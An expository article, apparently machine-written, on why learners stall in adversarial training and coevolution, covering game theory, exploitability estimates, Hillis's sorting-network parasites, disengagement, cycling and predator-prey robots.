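# Adversarial training and local optima: why learners stall against an adversary, and whether the skill they gain is robust

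## Learners, adversaries and local optima

Adversarial training improves a machine learning system by setting another system against it. The system being improved, called the learner, may be a game-playing program, a robot controller, an image classifier or a language model. The other, called the adversary, is rewarded when the learner fails. The learner then trains on the failures the adversary finds, and ideally the two push each other to a level that neither would reach alone. In practice, the learner often stops improving even though a new opponent could still beat it easily. The adversary may no longer find failures that help the learner improve, or the two may have settled into a pattern that small changes by either side don't break. Game theory and optimisation provide concepts for distinguishing these cases and for asking whether the learner's skill will hold up against an adversary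 it has not trained against.

Adversaries come in three forms. An opponent plays against the learner, as in Go or poker. A task setter chooses the maze, programming problem or disturbance that the learner must handle. A search procedure looks for inputs on which the learner fails, such as a slightly altered photograph that a classifier mislabels. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) covers all three. One of its methods picks opponents and environments together for two-player games, and another uses evolutionary search to find prompts that make language models produce undesirable outputs.

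Task setters need a more careful reward than the other two, because impossible tasks produce the most failures and teach the solver nothing. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a challenger that sets problems for a solver, and shows that the challenger's reward peaks at a solve rate strictly between 0 and 1. The paper argues that a sufficiently intelligent challenger still has strategies that leave the solver learning nothing useful.

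A fixed adversary, such as a frozen opponent or a static list of attacks, stays the same while the learner trains. A co-trained adversary changes along with the learner. Self-play is the special case in which the learner's opponent is a current or past version of itself.

### The max-min problem

Write $s(\theta, a)$ for the score of a learner with parameters $\theta$ against an attack $a$, where "attack" covers a strategy, a task or an altered input. Training against one fixed attack $a_0$ means finding the $\theta$ that maximises $s(\theta, a_0)$. Adversarial training aims at something harder:

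$$\max_\theta \min_a s(\theta, a)$$

In the formula, the adversary first finds the attack that gives each candidate $\theta$ its lowest score. The learner then picks the candidate whose lowest score is highest. Papers on classifiers usually track a loss, which the learner minimizes, so they write the same problem as min-max, with the sign flipped.

Suppose the learner has two policies to choose from and the adversary has two attacks.

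| | Score against attack 1 | Score against attack 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Policy B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The learner chooses A when it is trained on attack 1 alone. A is the best policy for that objective, so more computing power would only find it faster. The max-min objective selects B, which guarantees 0.7.

Average performance depends on how often each attack occurs. If attack 1 makes up a share $p$ of the contests, A averages $0.1 + 0.8p$ and B averages 0.7 regardless of $p$, so A has the higher average when $p$ exceeds 0.75. A learner that meets attack 2 in one contest out of five therefore still chooses A, which averages 0.74 but scores 0.1 in the worst case. Adding attack 2 to the training gives B the higher average only if that attack makes up more than a quarter of the contests.

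For classifiers, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set out the same contrast in terms of loss. Expected risk is the average loss over the data. Worst-case risk is the highest loss on any possible input, and computing it directly would take an exhaustive search of the input space. They use a compromise, which they call adversarial risk:

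$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'), y)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the data distribution, $x$ an input with correct label $y$, $m_\theta$ the model, $\ell$ the loss, and $N_\epsilon(x)$ the set of inputs within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. The measure takes the worst-case loss around each data point and averages it over the points. It does not test inputs further away, so a good value is evidence only about inputs near the data.

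### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. The adversary's best response to A is attack 2, while both attacks do equally well against B. The learner's best response is A against attack 1 and B against attack 2.

In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies in which each player's strategy earns the most it can against the others. Policy B paired with attack 2 is an equilibrium because the learner would drop to 0.1 by switching to A, and the adversary would gain nothing by switching to attack 1. Policy B paired with attack 1 is not an equilibrium, since the learner could earn 0.9 by switching to A.

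Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. Rock-paper-scissors needs this condition because any single choice loses to another, and its equilibrium is for both players to play each choice with probability one third. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria give the same expected score, called the value of the game. For policies A and B the value is 0.7.

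### Local optima and local equilibria

A local optimum is a solution that no small change improves, although a better one exists further away. It is like a minor summit where a hiker in fog finds that every step leads down, although a higher peak lies across a valley. Most training methods for neural networks take small steps and can stop in such places. In a game, each side's landscape also shifts as the other side changes its strategy, because how well a solution works depends on what the opponent does.

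A local equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by making a small change, but one side could by making a larger change. To get one from the example, we can assume that attacks 1 and 2 lie far apart, that every small variation of either attack works worse against A, and that every small change to A lowers its score against both. Neither side then gains from a small change when A faces attack 1 or when A faces attack 2.

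- With A against attack 1, the learner scores 0.9. A jump to attack 2 would cut that to 0.1, but the adversary only tries small variations and finds nothing better.
- With A against attack 2, the learner scores 0.1. A jump to B would lift it to 0.7, and small changes to A never get there.

The second pair looks like failure on any training chart, while the first looks like success. In the first, a better optimiser for the learner would not help, because the learner already has the best possible reply to the attack it faces. Progress can restart only if the adversary changes. A local equilibrium of a game therefore differs in practice from a local optimum of one objective, because the side that is stuck may be the one nobody set out to improve. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) suggests a similar problem in Go programs, where self-play against an opponent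 of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave the program in "local equilibria". The paper offers this as a likely remaining explanation after ruling out one feature of the network's design.

Games also lack some guarantees that ordinary optimisation provides. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give the example $f(x,y) = \sin(x+y)$, where one player picks $x$ to make $f$ small, the other picks $y$ to make it large, and neither randomises. Wherever the slope is zero, the players are either on a crest, which the $x$-player wants to leave, or in a trough, which the $y$-player wants to leave. The game therefore has no local or global equilibrium, and players who follow the slopes may never settle.

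The order of play matters too. Nash's definition suits players who move at the same time, but an attacker typically sees the finished classifier before acting. Jin and colleagues illustrate the difference with $f(x,y) = -x^2 + 5xy - y^2$ at the point $(0,0)$, where the $x$-player tries to lower $f$ and the $y$-player tries to raise it. If $y$ stays at 0, then $f = -x^2$, and the $x$-player gains by moving in either direction, so the point is not a local Nash equilibrium. But if the $y$-player answers each move with its best reply, $y = 2.5x$, then $f$ becomes $5.25x^2$, and any move away from 0 leaves the $x$-player worse off. They call such a point a local minimax point, meaning that the second player is at a local maximum and the first player cannot gain by a small move once the second has made its best small adjustment.

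Their result about training concerns gradient descent ascent, the standard procedure in which learner and adversary each follow their own slope. As the number of adversary steps per learner step grows without limit, the procedure's stable resting points become exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. A fast adversary therefore makes the learner's resting point more meaningful, but that point still only withstands small adjustments of the attack, and a distant one such as attack 2 can remain undiscovered.

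Worse, the best solution overall may not be a stationary point. In another of their examples, $f(x,y) = 0.2xy - \cos y$, the $x$-player's best worst-case choice is $x = 0$, where the adversary has two equally good replies, $y = \pi$ and $y = -\pi$. Against either reply alone, the slope pushes $x$ away from 0, so a learner that trains against one strong reply at a time will drift off the best solution.

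### Exploitability

Exploitability is how much a learner loses, compared with equilibrium play, when its opponent plays a best response. Policy A has an exploitability of $0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$, and B has 0. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages this shortfall over the players. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages what each player could gain by deviating alone, which gives the same number in two-player zero-sum games.

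Exact calculation requires a pass through the whole game tree. According to Timbers and colleagues, this is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit version, which has about $10^{160}$. The workaround is to freeze the learner and train a new adversary against it. Because the learner no longer changes, the adversary faces an ordinary single-player problem, and standard reinforcement learning applies.

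An adversary obtained this way may be weaker than the true best response, so the damage it does is a lower bound on exploitability. If a trained adversary reduces policy A to 0.4, the estimated exploitability is 0.3, but the true value is still 0.6. If the adversary finds only attack 1, A appears to have no weakness.

In small games, researchers can check how loose the bound is by comparing it with the true figure. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against agents produced by a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and recovered about 93% of the true figure in Leduc poker, a miniature poker game, and 97% in Liar's Dice. In large games there is no true figure to compare with. Their chess exploiter learned to beat an agent saved after 50,000 training batches but made no progress against versions saved after 100,000 or more. The later versions were presumably stronger, but the researchers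 favour the explanation that the exploiter never won a game and so had no signal to learn from. If so, the failure reflects the exploiter's limits as much as the chess agent's strength.

The same doubt applies to the agent in *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The paper reports that trained exploiters earned about 1.0 units per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. The agent clearly became harder for this kind of exploiter to beat, but the paper acknowledges that a better exploiter might have earned more. Trying several adversaries and keeping the most damaging result can tighten this lower bound on how much the agent can lose. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) does this with three exploiters built by different methods, and still labels the result a lower bound.

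### Win rates, robust and brittle competence

Robust competence is skill that holds up against both held-out adversaries, which the learner never met in training, and new adversaries trained to beat it. Brittle competence holds up only against the adversaries met in training. A high win rate against training partners is possible with either, because it is an average that rare disasters barely change, and it covers only the strategies those partners use. Policy A wins nine in ten contests against attack 1, yet it is as brittle as a policy can be in this example.

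Testing a learner against a strong outside opponent can also understate how exploitable it is. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player, who randomises evenly, will only tie on average with an opponent who always plays rock, although anyone who noticed the habit could win every round. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues found that a near-equilibrium player beat their reinforcement-learning agent by 0.72 per game, about 30% of what a perfect exploiter would have won. The agent was slightly more exploitable than one that acts at random.

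*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) compares two versions of an agent for two-against-two competitive Pokémon that share the same neural network. One version chooses its moves by computing an approximate equilibrium at each turn, while the other uses a simpler search rule that computes none. The two were level head to head, with the simpler version winning 51.7% of 2,048 games, and the simpler version did better against a fixed rule-of-thumb opponent (85.5% to 78.5%). Yu then tested both against an adversary that could read each agent's strategy and the hidden information before replying. The adversary won 83.6% of games against the simpler version and 49.6% against the equilibrium version, where 50% means no exploitation.

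The equilibrium version kept that protection only while it randomised. When it always played its most probable move, the adversary won 77.7% of games. These figures come from 256 games each and one training run, and the adversary searched only within the agent's own model of the game, so 49.6% does not guarantee safety. But the gap between the two versions is far too large to be due to chance, and games against fixed opponents had not revealed it.

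Robustness is usually a matter of degree. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess player with one obscure losing line and a player who always resigns are both maximally exploitable, and they suggest looking at how much training an exploiter needs. Tseng and colleagues make that idea one of three criteria for Go programs, requiring that beating the program take a large amount of computation. They also require that the program avoid game-losing blunders a human would not make and, more speculatively, that extra thinking time during play let it overcome its weaknesses. A program can meet one criterion and fail another, so anyone who claims that a learner is robust needs to state which attacks it faced and how much effort went into finding them.

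## Fixed tests and tests that evolve

Once a learner has found the best response to a fixed adversary, as with policy A and attack 1, it has nothing more to learn from that adversary. Many training runs stall well before that point. As the learner improves, it passes most of the tests, and good variants start to get the same scores as slightly better ones. Reaching a much better solution also often requires going through worse ones, which training discards. Researchers in evolutionary computation, who improve programs by repeated mutation and selection, had run into these problems by 1990. One remedy was to let the tests evolve as well.

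### Practice against one kind of opponent

A program that practises a board game against a perfect player never sees the positions that follow an opponent's blunder. It learns good replies along a few well-played lines, and a weaker opponent can lead it away from those lines within a few moves. Epstein (1994) studied this problem in *Toward an Ideal Trainer*, using programs that learn two-player board games with no hidden information. She compared several kinds of training opponent, examined the effect of trainer errors, and considered how best to measure a program's play after training.

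Her results suggest that training a program repeatedly on the same few lines of play prepares it too narrowly, even when that play is excellent. Random choices added variety but were unreliable preparation, presumably because a random move can lead to a new position that isn't important. Programs that directed their own training could overlook important situations. "Lesson and practice" training, which combines an expert's guidance with exploration that the program directs using what it knows, worked particularly well.

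One way to interpret these results is the proposal in *Learning in the Right Places* (1993) that games contain "key nodes", situations a learner must meet to become expert. The idea came from experiments with Hoyle, a program that starts with general game-playing knowledge and the rules of one game, then learns by competing. If key nodes exist, the trainer's strength matters less than whether its play brings the learner to them.

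Self-play can do that in some games. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, became strong by playing against itself. Pollack and Blair replicated some of its success with a 4,000-parameter network and simple hill-climbing, in which a network's fitness depended on how it did relative to its rivals. They concluded that TD-Gammon's success had more to do with the co-evolutionary structure of the task and the dynamics of backgammon than with Tesauro's learning method. The dice probably contributed, since they lead to varied positions whatever the players' strategies. This fits with Epstein's view that variety can either come from the game itself or be added deliberately to the training.

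### Hillis's sorting networks

The best-known early case for evolving the tests is Hillis's *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990). His learners were sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that has to work for every input. Each comparison checks two positions and swaps the numbers there if they are in the wrong order. For example, a network can sort three numbers by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Shorter networks allow faster sorting programs and smaller switching circuits.

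Testing a network is easier than it looks because a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any sequence, a result called the zero-one principle. Three inputs therefore need only 8 tests, and 16 inputs need $2^{16} = 65{,}536$. A faulty network can still pass most of these tests. Without its last comparison, the three-input network above sorts seven of the eight binary inputs. It fails only on 1, 1, 0, which it turns into 1, 0, 1, so a random binary test reveals the fault one time in eight.

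Hillis chose the 16-input problem, which several experts had already worked on. In 1962 Bose and Nelson found a network with 65 comparisons and conjectured that nobody could do better. Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, got down to 63 two years later. In 1969 Shapiro reached 62 and Green reached 60, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

Hillis evolved populations of 65,536 networks on a parallel computer with as many processors. Each network carried two copies of a genetic code with 60 positions. Where the copies agreed, the network got one comparison, and where they differed it got both, so a network could have 60 to 120 comparisons. Hillis allowed the longer networks because trimming a slightly long network that works may be easier than repairing a short one that doesn't. He also gave every network the same 32 opening comparisons, which most of the smallest known networks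 share, and filled the remaining positions at random.

In each generation, Hillis scored the networks by the percentage of inputs they sorted correctly, which a random sample of test cases can estimate. The higher-scoring half then bred with near neighbours on a two-dimensional grid. The individual test cases could vary, but the scoring was fixed in that the tests did not depend on the networks' weaknesses.

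One good solution, or a few equally good ones, typically appeared early and spread. Where two solutions met, crosses between them were not viable, so each kept its own area of the grid and the population usually made no further progress. The runs lasted up to 5,000 generations, and the best network they produced had 65 comparisons, which only matched the result from 1962.

### Why the networks stalled, and what the parasites changed

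Hillis blamed local optima for part of the stall. Later comparisons in a network depend on what earlier ones have done, so changing one comparison usually breaks something. A better arrangement may require several changes at once, and selection tends to remove networks with only some of those changes.

He also found that the tests had become too easy. After the first few generations, almost all viable networks sorted most of the test cases, so the scores did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones. Suppose one network fails on 1% of inputs and another on 2%, and each is tested on its own 20 random cases. The better network gets a perfect score with probability $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$, and the worse one with probability $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$. Both get perfect scores about 55% of the time, and selection then cannot favor the better one. Even the better network, if it has 16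 inputs, fails on about 655 of the 65,536 binary inputs.

To solve this, Hillis added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test cases, and its score was the number of those cases that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. Parasites mutated, recombined and bred just as the networks did. A network's score now depended on the parasites around it, so the two populations competed directly.

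The best network from the runs with parasites had 61 comparisons, fewer than Batcher's and Shapiro's designs and one more than Green's. Hillis gives two reasons for the gain, which correspond to the two causes of the stall.

- Parasites made local optima less stable. When many networks shared the same flawed design, test cases that exposed the flaw spread among the parasites and lowered that design's score. Rarer designs then had a relative advantage, even if they would have scored worse on random tests. A population that had been sitting on a peak found the peak sinking under it.
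- Parasites made testing cheaper. Only sets of cases that exposed weaknesses became common, so a few tests per network were enough, and each generation took much less computing time.

Hillis reports that runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites did not, even after tens of thousands.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's reputation might suggest. Hillis compares the best network from each method and says that runs with parasites were "consistently better and faster", but he does not say how many runs there were or how much they varied. The runs with parasites also lasted longer, although extra generations would probably have done little for populations that had already stalled. Hillis also tried varying the test cases over time and across the grid without evolving them, but he describes only the evolving version in detail. The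 paper therefore does not show how much of the gain came from the tests responding to the networks rather than just changing.

### Milder parasites

Rewarding a parasite for every failure it causes can make parasites so difficult that every network fails every test. All the networks then get the same score, so selection cannot favor the better ones. This is disengagement, the state in which one side wins nearly every contest. *Learning lessons from the common cold*, by Cartlidge and Bullock, proposed preventing it by making parasites less virulent. Their parasites earned the highest fitness when hosts won 25% of contests. This resembles the reward for a problem-setting challenger that peaks at an intermediate solve rate.

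They first tried it on a game designed to favour the parasites. Hosts and parasites were strings of 100 bits, and whichever had more ones won. Each parasite had two strings and could count a one from either at each position, so by chance it had ones at about 75 positions, compared with a host's 50. With ordinary parasites, both sides improved quickly. In a typical run they then disengaged from about generation 75 to generation 450, and both drifted back towards those chance levels. When parasites had three strings each, the two sides disengaged almost immediately and never re-engaged. Milder parasites kept the contest going in every run with three strings, and both hosts and parasites ended up better than they did with ordinary parasites.

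Cartlidge and Bullock then evolved sorting networks for 13 inputs, with 30 runs per condition, and tested each network on every binary input. Milder parasites clearly helped in populations of 25, but the advantage shrank at 50 and again at 100. This pattern fits disengagement as the cause, because a larger population is less likely to lose every contest. Cartlidge and Bullock call the evidence very suggestive but not conclusive, because they could not observe disengagement directly in such a complex problem. If they are right, severe parasites posed little risk to Hillis's population of 65,536 networks. Cartlidge and Bullock also suspect that a fixed target of 25% stopped hosts in the bit-counting game from reaching perfect scores.

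### Tests that respond, and populations that stay diverse

Pagie and Mitchell's *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search* reports repeated runs, which Hillis's paper lacks, but on a different problem. Each cell in a row of 149 starts with a value of 0 or 1, and after 320 steps every cell should hold whichever value was in the majority at the start. At each step, all the cells update by the same rule, which uses only a cell's own value and those of its three neighbours on each side.

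The crudest rules always end in all zeros, or always in all ones, and are right about half the time. Block-expanding rules use a rough heuristic, such as settling on all zeros unless the row contains a long block of ones, which they then spread across the row. Their accuracy is between 0.55 and 0.72. The best rules, called particle strategies, produce larger patterns that travel along the row and interact to determine the answer, and usually score 0.72 or more.

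Pagie and Mitchell ran three versions of their simulation 100 times each, all with 900 rules on a 30-by-30 grid. Only 2 runs with randomly generated tests produced a particle strategy, compared with 86 runs with evolving tests. The evolving tests developed "deceptive blocks", such as a long block of ones in a string made up mostly of zeros, which defeated the block-expanding rules that had survived random tests. In the third version, only the proportion of ones in a test could evolve, and their positions were random in every generation. Tests could still become harder but could not evolve deceptive blocks, and 23 runs produced a particle strategy. Much of the benefit of evolving tests therefore came from exploiting a specific weakness in the rules.

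The size of the gap depends partly on the baseline. The random tests covered all proportions of ones equally, so many had an obvious majority. Earlier studies had reported success rates from 0 to 40% for standard evolution and earlier forms of coevolution. The evolving tests were also restrained, much like Cartlidge and Bullock's parasites. A test scored nothing if the rule classified it correctly, and otherwise scored more the clearer its majority was, which favoured tests that a good rule could pass.

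All three versions used a grid, so the grid cannot explain the difference between them, but it may be necessary for evolving tests to work. Pagie and Mitchell cite earlier work by Pagie and Hogeweg in which the same kind of coevolution kept cycling between the two crudest strategies when individuals were constantly mixed across the grid. Without mixing, different regions could hold different strategies, and evolution produced good general solutions.

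Williams (2004), in *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning*, repeated and extended another of Pagie and Hogeweg's experiments, in which equations evolve to approximate a curved surface at 676 points. Coevolution on a grid produced acceptable equations in 78% of runs, while standard evolution produced none. Coevolution also did much better than complete evaluation, which tests each equation on all the points. This bears on Hillis's explanations, because complete evaluation should have solved the problem if small samples of easy tests were its only cause. A complete test still averages over many points that most candidates already handle, and it doesn't lower a solution's score for having become common.

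Work on digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time, separates the possible causes most clearly. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) let such programs obtain resources by performing any of nine logic functions. They measured a function's complexity by the number of basic logic operations it requires, from one to five. More complex functions earned no extra resources. A parasite could infect a host if the two shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's processing time.

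The most complex function evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without. An earlier study evolved it in 23 of 50 populations without parasites, but only by rewarding the simpler functions that lead up to it. Zaman and colleagues then changed what the parasites could do.

| Parasites | Diverse population | Change over time | Respond to the current hosts | Host complexity |
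|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | Lowest |
| One mutant at a time | No | Yes | Yes | No different from none |
| Frozen halfway through an earlier run | Yes | No | No | Intermediate |
| Replayed from an earlier run | Yes | Yes | No | Intermediate |
| Coevolving | Yes | Yes | Yes | Highest |

In the one-mutant condition, the researchers picked a single host that resisted the current parasite, then a single parasite that could infect that host, and repeated this for 50 rounds. Although each side kept overcoming the other, complexity rose no further than it did without parasites. Zaman and colleagues' explanation is that a diverse parasite population acts as a memory. Parasites in the full experiment often performed four or five functions, including ones that most hosts had abandoned. A host could not escape by going back to an old function, so it needed a new one, and the new ones were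 usually more complex. When hosts faced only one parasite at a time, old functions could become safe again.

The frozen parasites are the closest these experiments come to a strong fixed adversary. They were diverse and already well developed, and hosts that faced them became more complex than hosts that faced none, but less complex than hosts whose parasites kept evolving. Hosts also became less complex when the parasites replayed changes from an earlier run than when the parasites evolved in response to them. Change therefore helped less when it was not a response to the learner, which answers the question Hillis left open, at least for this system. The hosts drove the replayed parasites extinct in 30 populations, so many of those hosts spent part of the run with no adversary. But extinction cannot account for the whole difference, because the frozen parasites died out in only 3 of 49 populations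 and their hosts still became less complex than hosts with evolving parasites.

### When generality suffers

Evolving tests select for skill against the tests that have evolved, which may be unusual. In Pagie and Mitchell's study, the best particle strategies from runs with fully evolving tests averaged 0.76 accuracy on random strings, compared with 0.80 when only the proportion of ones could evolve. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the peculiar strings in the full version made the rules less general. The averages cover very different numbers of successful runs, so some of the gap could reflect which runs succeeded. Evolving tests made runs far more likely to find a good kind of strategy, but may have made that strategy work less well on ordinary inputs.

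There is little sign that these rules became hard to deceive, which could have explained their lower average accuracy, as it can for policy B. In one run, Pagie and Mitchell took five good rules from the final generation and tested them on strings from throughout the run. The rules did better on strings from the block-expanding period than on random strings with the same proportions of ones, so the old deceptive blocks now helped them. They did markedly worse on strings from the later period than on random ones, so a tester who had kept only the early attacks would have wrongly concluded that the rules were robust.

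Zaman and colleagues' hosts depended on their adversaries in another way. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up much less complex than those that kept their parasites, though still more complex than those that never had any. Hosts that evolved with parasites also became better at changing. Mutations that swapped one function for another in a single step were more than ten times as common in them as in hosts that evolved alone. These populations had therefore partly gained an ability to evolve away from whatever was currently infecting them, which is of no use to a learner once its training has stopped.

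## How a learner and a co-trained adversary stop improving

A co-trained adversary, unlike a fixed one, can keep finding new weaknesses as the learner improves. But each side trains against an opponent that is also changing, and the two can keep changing without either getting better. Pagie and Hogeweg's well-mixed populations, for example, kept switching between the two crudest strategies. Other pairs stop improving because one side wins every contest, or because both have drifted into play that gives neither any reason to change.

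### Cycling

Suppose the learner in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. The adversary's best response is paper, the learner's best response to paper is scissors, and the adversary's best response to scissors is rock. After three changes each, the learner is back at rock. Each change beat the opponent's current move, but the learner was fully exploitable throughout.

This can happen whenever strategies beat one another in a circle. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, studied such circles with simple "number games". In one game, each player is a pair of numbers, and the winner is the player with the higher number in the position where the two players differ less. For example, (4, 4) beats (3, 6) because the first numbers differ by 1 and the second by 2, and 4 is higher than 3. Similarly, (2, 5) beats (4, 4), and (3, 3) beats (2, 5). A learner that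 moved from (3, 6) to (3, 3) through these steps would beat its predecessor each time, but its second number would halve and its first would end up unchanged. Watson and Pollack distinguish a player's perceived performance, based on its contests, from its performance on an external measure, such as the sum of the two numbers.

Neural networks change gradually rather than jumping from rock to paper, but gradual changes can cycle too. Take $f(x,y) = xy$, where one player lowers $f$ by adjusting $x$ and the other raises it by adjusting $y$. The equilibrium is $(0,0)$. The slope of $f$ is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction, so if both players take a step of size $h$ at the same time, the new position is

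$$x' = x - hy, \qquad y' = y + hx$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

$$(x-hy)^2 + (y+hx)^2 = (1+h^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

because the terms $-2hxy$ and $+2hxy$ cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$. With $h = 0.1$, the distance grows by a factor of $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$ over 100 steps, while the pair makes about one and a half laps around the equilibrium. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it: 1,000 steps of size 0.01 cover about the same number of laps and still end 5% further out. If the players take turns instead, so that the second responds to the first's new position, they stop spiralling outwards but keep circling.

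On a training chart, cycling usually appears as a score that swings from one side's favour to the other's. In the $xy$ game with simultaneous steps, the swings grow about 2.7-fold over those 100 steps. The chart can also look flat, because the average win rate may stay near 50% if many variants train together at different points of the cycle.

### Disengagement

A one-number version of these games, in which the higher number wins, illustrates disengagement. Suppose the learners range from 20 to 30 and the adversaries from 60 to 70. The adversaries win every contest, so both populations drift at random, as they did in Cartlidge and Bullock's bit-counting game. The learners' win rate stays at 0% and the adversaries' at 100%, even though the individuals in both populations are still changing.

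A small early lead can trigger the stall. In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon tested a method that removes any individual after a set number of defeats. They used two populations of simulated creatures that compete to grab a box. One population would discover a somewhat effective technique while the other was still poorly adapted. The technique then spread until every member of the first population could beat every member of the second.

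They solved this by comparing members of the same population. Two individuals each face the same opponent, and the one with the better score wins the comparison, even if both lost to the opponent. In the number game, a learner at 30 loses to an adversary at 65 by 35 points and a learner at 20 loses by 45, so selection favors the learner at 30. Miconi and Channon report that this eliminates disengagement, but only for tasks that measure the margin of a result. If a contest yields only a win or a loss, the solution has to be in how adversaries are chosen. Miconi and Channon mention Cartlidge and Bullock's milder parasites and Ficici and Pollack's proposal to select adversaries directly for how well they discriminate between learners.

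A milder imbalance also slows learning. *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) trained hill-climbing backgammon networks against frozen copies from three stages of an earlier run. Against the weakest copy, learning was fast while the win rate was near 50% and slowed as the win rate rose. Against the strongest, learning was very slow at first and sped up as the win rate approached 50%. Networks that played against their own current version outperformed all those trained against frozen copies, presumably because such an opponent is always about equally strong.

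### Mediocre stable states

Evenly matched opponents can still stop improving. Pollack and Blair model training as a game between a teacher, which looks for weaknesses, and a student, which avoids correction. The student can avoid correction by playing well, or by keeping play within a narrow range where the teacher finds nothing to correct. In self-play, the same system fills both roles and may settle into the narrow kind of play, which Pollack and Blair call a mediocre stable state. This state is an equilibrium of the training process but not of the game the learner is supposed to master. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) compares it to a local optimum in ordinary evolution.

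A learner and its adversary can stop improving without any intention to collude. In Pollack and Blair's method, a mutated challenger changes the current champion only if it wins most of their games. In a game like noughts and crosses, a champion that can always force a draw is never changed, even if it can do little else. In games without draws, the two sides could take turns to win. Pollack and Blair played each sequence of dice rolls twice, with the sides swapped. If the second player's poor replies always let the first player win, every pair of games would end one-all and the champion would never change. The win rate would stay at 50%, just as it would between two experts. Warning signs are more draws, less variety in the positions that arise, and no improvement against opponents from outside the pair.

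Pollack and Blair think that backgammon makes such arrangements hard to sustain and that this helped TD-Gammon. Draws are impossible, and the dice keep play varied. Players can recover from early mistakes. Pollack and Blair checked this by letting one of their networks play itself and estimating each side's chances from positions throughout the game, using 200 sequences of dice rolls per position. As long as the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85%. Almost every move therefore affected the result and gave the network something to learn from. Dice alone don't guarantee this, since in Monopoly an early lead in property tends to grow and the losing player's later moves matter little.

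Their main evidence was that such a crude learning method worked at all. Their best networks won 40% to 45% of games against Pubeval, a moderately good program trained on human experts' preferences. They believed TD-Gammon's networks had reached about this level in 1992. Even in backgammon, however, only one of ten repeat runs with the same settings produced a competitive network. The other nine had apparently raised the number of wins required of a challenger too early. All ten runs succeeded once that requirement depended on how often challengers were winning.

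Gerald Tesauro disputed the comparison in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998). He tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval, and one of about the same size as the hill-climbing network won nearly 56% of games. He estimated the difference between the two at 400 to 550 rating points, at least as large as the gap between an average human player and a world-class one. When he repeated the hill-climbing experiment, the best network won 41%. When it stopped improving, its weights were still so small that it could compute only a nearly linear function of the board. On this account, the hill-climbing networks stalled because of their search method, regardless of their opponents.

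Tesauro's figures undermine the claim that TD-Gammon's learning method mattered little. It is still plausible that backgammon's structure protects self-play from mediocre stable states, but the backgammon results alone don't establish this, because both programs played the same game. A direct test would train the same learner on a version of the game without dice, which neither paper does.

### Predator and prey robots

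Cycling and forgetting are easiest to see in Nolfi and Floreano's *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, which simulated pairs of small wheeled robots in a square arena with 47 cm sides. The predator had a camera. The prey could move twice as fast but had only infrared sensors, which detected objects within 3 or 4 cm and had blind spots at the rear left and rear right. A simple neural network controlled each robot. The predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 500 time steps, and otherwise the prey scored 1.

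Nolfi and Floreano evolved 100 predators and 100 prey for 100 generations and repeated this ten times. They tested each robot against the best opponents from the ten previous generations, and the top 20 on each side produced the next generation. In every run, the predators alternated between chasing the prey and lying in wait for them, while the prey alternated between hiding near a wall and moving fast around the arena.

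| | Prey hides | Prey keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| Predator chases | Predator usually wins | Prey usually wins |
| Predator waits | Prey usually wins | Predator usually wins |

No cell of the table is stable, because whichever side is losing can do better by switching strategies. The prey usually switched first and the predators followed. In the best run, fast-moving prey appeared at generation 21, disappeared after 15 generations, and came back at generations 58 and 98. Waiting predators appeared at generation 10, gave way to chasers after 28 generations, and returned at generation 57. Testing against the previous ten generations did not prevent this cycling, probably because a strategy could be out of use for longer than that. The same basic experiment on physical robots had similar dynamics, so the simulation doesn't seem to have caused the cycling.

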